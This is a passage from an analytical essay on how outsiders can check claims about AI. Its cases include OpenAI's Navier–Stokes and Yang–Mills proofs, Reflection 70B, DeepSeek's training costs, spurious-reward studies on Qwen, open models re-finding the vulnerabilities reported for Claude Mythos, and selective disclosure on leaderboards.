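OpenAI could avoid the mismatch by discarding the paper and having an AI system translate the code back into English. Bastounis and colleagues reply that someone would then have to check the translation. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. But this result concerns all possible texts, and it does not rule out experts comparing one paper with one piece of code.

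Openness helped here in one respect, because OpenAI had released both documents and the three mathematicians could compare them and publish their findings four weeks later. They used GPT-6 Astra to help, and it described each mismatch after about three minutes, but they had told it which passage to examine. They call the manual checking "delicate and highly time consuming".

Few people have that much time, and in October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts at once. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. According to Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية*, 42% of the published proofs had no Lean version. If that figure is right, about 300 manuscripts need human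 referees before anybody can rely on them. Most of these papers could wait years for a competent reader, even though anyone is free to check them.

### The intended problem, and the model's part in solving it

Even if the paper and code matched perfectly, OpenAI might not have answered the question that mathematicians cared about. The Clay Institute's official text gives four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Proving A or B means showing that a flow stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid, while proving C or D means showing that blow-up can happen, with a smooth outside force allowed. OpenAI proved C and D, with such a force driving a fluid that starts at rest, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains.

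C does not contradict A, because A covers only fluids with no external force acting on them. A mathematician can therefore accept OpenAI's theorem and still want to know whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) reported on 21 September that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". The two sides agree on what the theorem says but disagree about which question the prize was for, so checking the proof will not settle the dispute.

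OpenAI has said it will not claim the money, so the dispute may go without an official ruling for some time. Press coverage of the result has differed. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), treated the matter as settled. In November the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant still counted six of the seven problems as unsolved.

The proof is also much better evidence about fluids than about the model's capability. Along with the theorem, OpenAI announced that its system had solved the problem in about 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's own tools. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI learned of their approach before it started. The company admits that it began after hearing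 rumours of a breakthrough, but denies having used the pair's prompts or proofs. According to The Pioneer, it also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

Outsiders can't settle this from the 166 pages or the code. They would need the training data, the agents' messages and the instructions staff gave the agents, and OpenAI has kept the model itself private. Anyone with a computer can verify the theorem, but people have to take the company's word for how much the model contributed. Even if the pair's work did help, the system produced a proof that nobody had published before, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the result as copying.

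### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions fit experiments extremely well, but mathematicians want a proof that it makes sense without approximations. The Clay problem is to give that proof of "existence" and to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

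On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory. It also claimed proofs of the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and of "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particle physics. On the same day it announced results on two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and released the model's output for both at once. It gave the 1,147-page Yang–Mills manuscript only to a group of five physicists, made up of the Nobel laureate David Gross, who led it, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

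The committee said publicly that it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. On 10 November it said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a report from *The Economist*, the physicists had checked that the code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the long manuscript, and they withheld it until later in November, when they released it after more criticism.

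There is a reasonable case for waiting. The committee said it had received an important claim that it had not expected or requested, and felt responsible for checking it before passing it on. A false proof of a famous problem can waste months of other people's time, and a text this long could do so even if it were correct. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes paper three days after its agents reached the solution, and mathematicians found it nearly unreadable. The committee also compared the formal statement with the problem, which Lean cannot do. Waiting delayed public access to the code by fifteen days, and physicists already trusted the theory's predictions.

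But OpenAI did not wait to announce the result. The committee had compared itself to the moderators of a preprint server, who look at papers before posting them. A reader of *Not Even Wrong*, a blog by Peter Woit of Columbia University, objected that such moderators do not post extraordinary titles and abstracts while keeping back the papers. For two weeks newspapers could repeat a claim that no outside expert could test. OpenAI's own advisory group sided with the critics and called for immediate release, according to Woit's post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The company had set up this panel of nine unpaid mathematicians after the Navier–Stokes dispute, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*. Woit complained in another post, *Getting Access*, that the committee was keeping the proofs for its own use.

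Publication produced an objection that the committee's approval had not settled. A common way to construct a theory like this is to replace space and time with a grid and make the grid finer and finer. A "compactness" argument can show that some of these approximations approach a limit without establishing much about that limit. It might describe particles that never affect one another, which would not be Yang–Mills theory. The official problem text, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, doesn't accept such an argument as a solution to the existence part unless other methods establish the limit's properties. The day after the code came out, Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved existence only in this excluded sense, and that its press release was therefore misleading.

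Woit is a fierce critic of hype in physics, and nobody should take his reading as final. Jaffe sat on the committee that approved the code, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone", though he expects the mass gap to take much longer. All three could be right if the result is valuable mathematics but not the existence proof that the prize requires. Woit's objection is about what the theorem says, not whether its proof is valid. When he heard of the announcement in October, he complained that OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "existence". Any advantages of checking a long proof in private don't apply to the theorem's statement, so the company could have published the exact statement that day, with the definitions, and left the 1,147 pages with the committee. Experts could then have raised the objection before newspapers reported that the committee was satisfied.

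The case for withholding the manuscript also became much weaker once the code was public. Woit reports that within hours other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the code. Those explanations may differ from the code, just as the Navier–Stokes paper does, but readers can at least check them against the code.

By late November, everything OpenAI had given the committee was public. The Lean code supports the theorem about pure Yang–Mills theory, while the argument over the prize text continues. The claims about quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model are less well supported, because the committee's assessments of them are, in Woit's words, "highly incomplete". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he argues that the supposed completion of the Standard Model has nothing to do with that model, because the manuscript includes no Higgs field, which the model needs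 to give particles their mass. He made this criticism about a month after the announcement, as soon as he could read the manuscript.

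## Judging what outsiders can learn from released weights

Readers have to run a model to check its benchmark score, and downloaded weights let them run a copy that the developer can't change. Weights are weaker evidence about what the model cost to make, why it does well on a test and whether it was safe to release.

### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small New York startup called HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on X as "the world's top open-source model". He said he had trained Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B to check its own answers before giving them. VentureBeat (2024) interviewed him and printed his benchmark scores. It later explained, in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted, that it didn't have the time or resources to run its own tests.

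Outsiders needed a day or two to check Shumer's claim that he had improved Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. By 7 September Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had tested the released weights on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The model scored the same as Meta's older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B. Somebody else compared the released model with Meta's and concluded that Shumer had started from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. Customers who could only send questions to the model would have found it much harder to work out which model he had started from.

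Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong, leaving the public weights a mixture of several models, and that the version on his company's servers did better (The Decoder, 2024). He then gave a few testers access to a private API. Artificial Analysis got results that were impressive but lower than the original claims, and said it could not verify which model it was testing. Within two days, the same testers had a firm answer from the weights but an uncertain one from the API. Shumer apologised on 10 September and later conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, 2024).

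About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem along with weights, data, training scripts and test code. He had found a bug in the scoring code. VentureBeat reported that the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and on the easier GSM8K from 99.2% to 95.2%, while MMLU rose from 89.9% to 90.9%. Many people still didn't believe him. One sceptic pointed out that he could have spent the month training a new model to fit his story. People who downloaded the October weights could test them, but they couldn't tell whether the same weights had produced the September scores.

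The error in the claim about Reflection was easy to catch. The claim was a score on a public test that took little compute to run, and thousands of hobbyists and competitors wanted to try the model anyway.

### DeepSeek's training cost

A few months later, far more people were misled by a true figure. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model with a technical report that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. This was the cost of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in the same passage that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips.

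Few people outside the field noticed until 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Its app went to the top of Apple's American download chart, and newspapers and investors began to repeat that a Chinese startup had matched the best American models for under $6 million. Many compared that sum with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, but it covered the computing for a single training run, while the billions bought equipment that would be used for many. The figure was also for V3 and left out the further training that produced R1. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. The cost figure can't explain the whole fall, because R1 really was good and that surprised investors too.

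Corrections came within days. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that training his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, the figure readers should have been given for comparison. Amodei, as a competitor, had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, and SemiAnalysis was estimating from outside. But readers didn't have to trust either of them to see the main mistake, because DeepSeek had ruled out the popular reading in its own report.

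The weights helped outsiders check part of DeepSeek's account of its training. They show how large the model is and that it uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, or fragment of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The report assigns 2.664 million chip-hours to the main stage of training, so each chip would have had to average about 340 trillion operations per second. The H800 chip can perform almost 1,000 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work, so the claimed hours are believable. Still, the number of tokens comes from DeepSeek's report, and outsiders could not learn from the weights how many earlier runs had failed.

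In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, in which DeepSeek gave the cost of the extra training as $294,000. Several news reports presented this as the cost of the whole model, leaving out the V3 training run that R1 was built on. This repeated a mistake that had been corrected eight months earlier.

### Random rewards and Qwen

In 2025 many research groups were using reinforcement learning to try to make language models better at mathematics. In the usual method, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes whatever led to the right answers more likely. A large share of these groups worked on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The weights were free, the smaller versions ran on modest hardware, and the models' scores rose readily with training.

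*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested training that gave models rewards at random, whether or not their answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo, two other open model families, improved little or got worse. A group that tested a new reward only on Qwen and saw a gain of twenty points would have learned almost nothing about the reward, because random rewards could produce a similar gain.

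One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same result and attributed it to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. On new problems that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) later found the same pattern of memorization in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and none in Llama or OLMo. On this view, training with random rewards only drew out answers that were already in the model.

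Shao and colleagues had proposed a different explanation. The training method they used limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of any piece of output, typically to 20% either way. If the model shows a habit 90% of the time, the upper limit would be 108%, so it never restricts rewards, but the lower limit stops penalties from pushing the habit below 72%. For a habit at 2%, the limits are 2.4% and 1.6%, so both rewards and penalties are restricted. Random rewards and penalties therefore don't quite cancel out, and the model's common habits grow stronger. One of Qwen's common habits was to reason by writing code, which happened to be associated with right answers.

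Critics of this account, whom *Checking the Checkers* also covers, reply that the effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, sixteen times, and the two versions came out differently. Random rewards that happened to favor good answers can't explain the difference, because both versions received the same rewards. Something in the model being trained must matter, but researchers haven't yet agreed on what it is.

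Released weights helped cause this error. Dozens of groups published separate papers, but they shared a model and often a benchmark, so one peculiarity of Qwen could inflate all their results at once. Released weights also made it possible to expose the error, since outsiders could not have retrained a closed model with random rewards. The correction came within a few months of the start of the boom, and it gave later researchers a simple precaution, which is to test on more than one model family and on questions newer than the model. But Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour that the data included the test problems. They could search for the problems directly in OLMo's training data, which its developers release along with the weights.

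### Looking for the Mythos flaws with open models

Outsiders often want to check claims about models they can't download. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of unknown security flaws in important software, and it limited access to selected organisations. Several groups responded by testing whether models that anyone can use would find the same flaws. Such tests can show that Anthropic exaggerated how exceptional Mythos is, but not that Mythos lacks the abilities Anthropic described.

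The groups also had few flaws to work with. According to Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, more than 99% were still secret because they hadn't been repaired. Most attempts concentrated on two that were public. In FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, a function copied data from the network into a 128-byte space without checking that it would fit. This is a textbook mistake, but it had been there for 17 years. The other flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old, the oldest Anthropic had reported. Spotting it requires noticing that certain very large numbers wrap round and pass two checks, when no number should pass both.

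Stanislav Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws, so he has an interest in the view that the surrounding system matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight models, most of them open-weight, the faulty function by itself, with some explanation of its setting. For the OpenBSD flaw, his prompts also told them to consider numbers wrapping around. He later ran a harder test in *System Over Model*. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another security company, provided the whole file and a plain request to find the flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled test, run at University College London. It covered six flaws, with three attempts at each, and a person judged every answer.

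| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, with hints | Found by all 8 models | Found in full by 1 of 8 |
| Fort, second test | The whole file, with prompts tuned to this kind of flaw | 6 of 9 runs, across three open-weight models | No result given |
| Semgrep | The whole file, plain prompt | DeepSeek R1: 0 of 8 runs | DeepSeek R1: 0 of 8 runs |
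| David and Gervais | The whole file, general advice on kinds of flaw | Kimi K2: 0 of 3 runs | Kimi K2: 0 of 3 runs |

The open models did well when people had already done much of the searching, and badly otherwise. The closed models in these tests struggled too. None of the three that Semgrep tested got either flaw fully right when given the whole file, and in the London test GPT-5.5, the best performer, succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts across the six flaws. Kimi K2 found none in 18 attempts, although it put forward more candidates than either of the other two models. Its failure is weak evidence about the open models of 2026, since the version tested dates from July 2025.

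Fort's first result weakened within days, partly because of open weights. A reader, Chase Brower, gave the repaired FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, one of the open models in the test, and it still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and ran it properly. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b each reported a flaw in all three runs on the faulty code and all three on the repaired code, so their reports could not help a programmer tell the two apart. Only the larger GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs. Fort added these results to his article.

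FreeBSD's core has about 35,000 files, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would produce 350 false reports for somebody to investigate. To reduce false alarms, Fort had the models review their own findings over several rounds in his second test. The three open models then correctly passed the repaired code in eight of nine runs, and GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong every time before, was right every time. This is good evidence for his view that the system matters a lot. But when he scanned all of FreeBSD's core, he used a small closed model from OpenAI, and people and coding assistants had to check the 30 to 40 most promising of its hundreds of findings. Some were real flaws that nobody had reported.

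Vidoc Security, which also sells security software, found the OpenBSD flaw without using open weights. It had Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model on general sale, divide each file into sections and examine them separately, and the model found the flaw in all three runs. In Semgrep's test, the same model had missed it in all eight. How the tester divided the work affected the result here more than who held the weights did. Anyone who saw only one of these results would draw a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about Opus 4.6.

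Other results favour the open models. *Code-Augur* (2026), an academic project, reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, working inside a purpose-built harness, found for $1.39 a flaw in the wolfSSL security library that Mythos had reported. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model beat Mythos at finding one common type of website flaw that lets users open other people's records. Semgrep warns that it scored Mythos by a different method, and that Mythos was looking for many kinds of flaw at once.

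In the AISLE and Vidoc tests, cheap models recognised some of the published flaws when somebody pointed them at the right place. The more alarming half of Anthropic's claim was that Claude Mythos could make working attacks, and none of the cheap models made one. The tests therefore don't support The Decoder's headline that the "myth" of Mythos "crumbles". Fort says he doesn't doubt that Mythos is very capable.

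Open weights do have one lasting advantage for this kind of dispute, which is that the same copy stays available. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026), a repeat of an earlier study of flaw detection, also makes this point. OpenAI released the GPT-OSS models in August 2025, before Anthropic published the flaws, so a copy from that date cannot have been trained on text about them. Someone who doubts Fort's figures in 2030 will still be able to run his tests on the same models.

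### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether an open model can stand in for a closed one depends on how far behind it is. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average on its general capability index. The gap looks wider in computer security. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate of four to seven months. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5, and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

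With a gap like this, an open model's failure to match a closed one is weak evidence about the company's claims. The company may be right about its model, or the testers may have used a poor harness or tried a few months too early. By the time an open model is good enough for a fair comparison, the company has usually announced something newer.

The lag is also a rough measure of warning time. If the institute's estimate held for Mythos, a model with similar skills would be free to download between August and November 2026, whatever Anthropic decided about access. Software companies that treated Mythos's restricted release as permanent protection would underestimate their risk, and so would anyone who was reassured by the failures of open models in April. But three to seven months is an average from past releases, and developers of open models could fall further behind or stop publishing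 their best work.

### Releases that nobody can take back

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for releasing weights, sets out what people should do when they claim that an open model is dangerous. They should identify the threat, describe how large it would be without open models, and describe the defences that already exist. They should then give evidence of the marginal risk, which is the danger that open models add, say how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. For example, a model that writes convincing scam emails adds little danger if criminals already have plenty of such emails and spam filters catch most of them.

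When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some, usually the comparison with what people could already do. Overstating risk has been a common error. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The framework doesn't always favour release, though. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, and low for automated discovery of software flaws.

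That last judgement was about the models of early 2024. Two years later, models were finding flaws that experts had missed for decades. A developer who relied on the judgement in 2024 would probably have done no harm, because models were still weak at this. But a developer who relied on it in 2026 could not withdraw the weights after reading a better study. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from Z.ai, the company that makes the GLM models, call release one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. OpenAI could correct its caution over GPT-2 in nine months by releasing the full model, but it could not have withdrawn a released model that turned out to be dangerous.

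Release also makes some mistakes about risk harder to find. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious use and block the customer. Tse and colleagues point out that once people run copies on their own machines, the developer can't see what they do or trace misuse back to its source. Attackers can train away the safeguards and share the altered copy, and ordinary users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they train the model further for harmless purposes. A developer's fix reaches only those who choose to install it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore lists open-weight AI among the factors that make attacks by terrorists and other rogue actors more likely.

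Supporters of release rightly argue that thousands of outside researchers can look for dangers that a small internal team missed, and can attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. They will find more dangers, and find them sooner, than outsiders restricted to a chat page. But they start looking only when the criminals do. If they discover on the third day that a model gives real help with a weapon, they have corrected the system card, but the people they were worried about already have the model. Three days is quick for correcting a claim about a benchmark score, as with Reflection, but it could be too slow for some claims about risk, including those that trials of beginners in biology laboratories try to test.

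Supporters can also argue that one more release hardly matters if someone else will publish a similar model in a few months. This is often true, and it is why marginal risk is a useful measure. But the measure also lets danger build up unnoticed. If ten developers release models in turn, and each model raises an amateur's chance of carrying out a serious attack by one percentage point over the previous one, every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of one point. Together they have raised the chance by ten points, though no single decision was the mistake. Comparing each model with those available at a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival, would reveal the total.

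Kapoor and colleagues are right that critics should have to show what risk a release adds, and most of the feared harms from early open models did not appear. The burden of proof should shift away from critics as models improve, because withholding a safe model delays useful access by some months, while a dangerous model, once released, may remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Tse and colleagues reach a similar position from the perspective of a company that publishes its weights. They want developers of open models to set a lower threshold than developers of closed models for treating a dangerous ability as a warning, and to apply it before release.

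## Judging whether the published evidence has been selected

A developer can mislead the public with accurate figures by withholding the trials that went badly. If the model's weights are available, outsiders can run the missing trials themselves, but only if they think of them. Still, economists have given a good reason to hope that developers can't profit for long from withholding results.

### When silence gives bad news away

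Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) are the usual sources for the argument that a seller will end up revealing everything, even if no law requires it. Milgrom imagines a salesman who can conceal any fact about his product but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising.

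Suppose AI developers run a security test on their models, and each model is equally likely to score 90, 60 or 30. Hospitals can't see the scores unless the developers publish them, and they pay according to the score they expect. If every developer kept quiet, hospitals would expect the average, 60. A developer with a 90 would earn more by publishing, so it publishes. Hospitals then know that a silent developer has a 60 or a 30, and they expect 45. The developer with a 60 therefore publishes too. Only a developer with a 30 still has any reason to stay silent, so hospitals take silence to mean a 30, and hiding the score gains nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

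Vague statements don't help the seller either. Milgrom lets the seller say something true but imprecise, such as "our model scored at least 50". A wary buyer assumes the lowest possible score that fits the statement, which in this example is 60, so a developer whose model scored 90 will prefer to give the exact figure.

The result depends on the buyer's "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that the seller withholds information only when it is very unfavourable. Disclosure must also cost nothing, and the buyer must be able to tell when the seller is withholding something. If these conditions held for AI, selective disclosure (publishing the results that suit the publisher and withholding the rest) would be a minor problem.

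### Silence with an innocent explanation

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye studied what happens when buyers don't know whether the seller has any evidence to disclose. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad enough news can then hide among sellers who have no news.

Suppose there are twelve developers, and six never ran the security test. Of the other six, two scored 90, two scored 60 and two scored 30. The untested models are no better or worse than the rest, so they would average 60. If the two developers who scored 30 stay silent, hospitals see eight developers with no published score, whose models would average (6 × 60 + 2 × 30) ÷ 8 = 52.5. A developer with a 60 still does better by publishing, but a developer with a 30 gains 22.5 points by staying silent, so the unravelling stops there. The hospitals' estimate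 is right on average, but they can't tell which of the eight models are dangerous, and the six honest developers who had nothing to publish each lose 7.5 points of reputation.

A few untested models are enough to let developers hide poor results by staying silent. If only one developer in ten had skipped the test, hospitals would expect 37.5 from a silent developer, so a developer with a result of 30 would still look better by not publishing it.

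Outsiders seldom know which tests an AI developer ran. A developer may have a good reason to withhold a result, for instance because the details would help someone make a weapon. But another developer can give the same reason for withholding a result that is merely embarrassing, and readers will find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

Even buyers who could draw the right conclusion from silence may also fail to do so. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other players to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated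 feedback. In the hospital example, if buyers kept expecting a 60 from any silent developer, a developer with a 30 would gain 30 points by saying nothing, and a developer with a 60 would have no reason to publish.

Professional buyers with money at stake may be warier than players in a laboratory game. But readers of AI claims get very little of the feedback that those players needed. Someone who trusts a system card rarely learns which results it left out.

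### How a run of honest studies can establish something false

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) shows with a model that a whole field can also mislead its readers when every researcher reports honestly. In the model, researchers repeatedly test one claim, and each study either supports it or finds no effect (a null result). Supporting results are more likely to be published, because researchers find them more worth writing up and journals find them more interesting. Readers know how often such studies are wrong and adjust their belief correctly after each published result, except that they don't allow for the missing null results. The process stops when readers are nearly certain either way, and a claim they accept is called "canonized".

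Suppose someone claims that a certain chatbot makes beginners better at breaking into computers, and the claim is false. Each study of the claim has a 5% false-positive rate, so one study in twenty will find an effect by chance. Each also has 80% power, so it would find a real effect four times in five.

If a study has a 0.80 chance of supporting a true claim and a 0.05 chance of supporting a false one, a supporting result is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds on the claim by 16. A null result is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 times as likely if the claim is false, so it divides the odds by 4.75. A supporting result is therefore stronger evidence than a null one, and it takes about 1.78 null results to cancel it (4.75^1.78 ≈ 16).

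If researchers run 2,000 studies of this false claim, about 100 will support it by chance and 1,900 will give null results. If they publish all 100 supporting studies, readers need 178 published null results, or 9.4% of the 1,900, to cancel them. This share, *r*, makes the average change in the logarithm of the odds zero, so 0.05 × ln 16 = 0.95 × *r* × ln 4.75, which gives *r* = 0.1386 ÷ 1.480 ≈ 0.094.

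| Share of null results published | Supporting studies in print | Null studies in print | Average effect of one published study on readers' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 95 | multiplies them by 1.94 |
| 9.4% | 100 | 178 | none |
| 20% | 100 | 380 | multiplies them by 0.52 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,900 | multiplies them by 0.26 |

In the top row, each new publication nearly doubles readers' odds on a false claim. Ten studies in that proportion would take readers from even odds to about 750 to 1 in favour of it. Nissen and colleagues find that when few null results are published, demanding more evidence before accepting a claim gives little protection. If the studies are also error-prone, demanding more evidence even raises the chance that a false claim is accepted, because a longer run of studies makes it less likely that chance results will lead readers to reject it.

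The break-even share also rises when researchers try several analyses and report only the one that gave a positive result. If this raises the actual false-positive rate to 25% while readers still assume 5%, the break-even share rises from 9.4% to 59% by the same calculation.

Readers who knew about the filter could correct for it. If they knew that only one null result in twenty is published, they would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.93 for a supporting study and divide them by about 39 for a null one. They would then quickly reject the false claim using the same publications. Readers rarely know that rate, though, and the paper says it is usually impossible to estimate accurately. In Dye's case, hospitals lacked similar information because they didn't know what the silent developers had in their files.

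Medicine is one of the few fields where unpublished results can be tracked, because American drug companies have to register trials with the regulator. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of 74 registered antidepressant trials. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive results as positive. They published three of 24 negative results as negative, and another five recast as positive. The share of negative results published as negative was therefore 12.5%, close to the break-even in the worked case.

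The model leaves out some things that help in practice. Researchers lose interest in claims that keep giving mixed results, and may abandon them before anyone is certain. Null results can also become easier to publish once a claim is famous, because finding nothing is then surprising, and the paper shows that this greatly reduces the number of false claims that become accepted. Selective publication also misleads readers less when a result in either direction would be newsworthy. If a chatbot has no effect on how much people trust their government, some studies will find by chance that it raises trust and others that it lowers it. Both kinds will get published, and a reader who compares them will see that they disagree.

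In AI, publication can also favour null results. A company testing its own model for dangerous abilities would like to find none, and will gladly publish "we found no significant help for attackers". If companies publish the reassuring results and withhold the alarming ones, readers will underestimate a real danger. Nissen and colleagues find that true claims are almost always accepted, whether researchers publish few of their null results or all of them. But a true claim could be rejected if the results supporting it are withheld, as they would be here. Academic researchers and journalists get more attention for alarming results, which pushes them towards overstating risk, but we should not expect the two biases to cancel.

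### Choosing among other people's studies

Someone who does no research can mislead the public by selectively passing on real studies. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, call this selective sharing. They discuss the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies publicised research of this kind because it drew attention away from cigarettes. The research was sound, so fact-checking it would not have turned up an error.

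Small studies make it much easier to mislead people by selecting results. Suppose an AI assistant correctly answers 60% of a certain type of medical question, and researchers can ask it 1,000 questions in all. If they split these into 100 studies of ten questions each, about 17 studies will find, by chance, that the assistant is wrong more often than right. A rival company could send only those 17 to newspapers. If the researchers instead run ten studies of 100 questions each, the chance that even one study finds this is only about one in six. The assistant's maker could also mislead people by sending out only the small studies in which it got nine or ten answers right.

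Weatherall and colleagues point out that scientists have strong incentives to run small studies, which are cheaper and quicker to publish. They also advise policymakers to watch for people repeatedly using a small number of studies to prove a point when others exist. In their simulations, hearing from more scientists protected policymakers especially well when nobody counted the same study twice. A journalist who receives the 17 unfavourable studies would do better to ask how many studies there were altogether than to check each of the 17 for mistakes.

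### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selected evidence in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry statistical model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. By early 2025 the press and the industry treated these rankings as the standard comparison between models.

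*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies enter several versions of a model anonymously and publish only the score of the version they preferred. The site had not announced this policy. Using head-to-head comparisons between models collected from January to March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private versions to Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had 16 more from Meta. The researchers found none from any university.

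This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. The scores in the paper have margins of error of about plus or minus 20 points. At that level of error, the best of 27 identical versions would on average score about 20 points above its true score.

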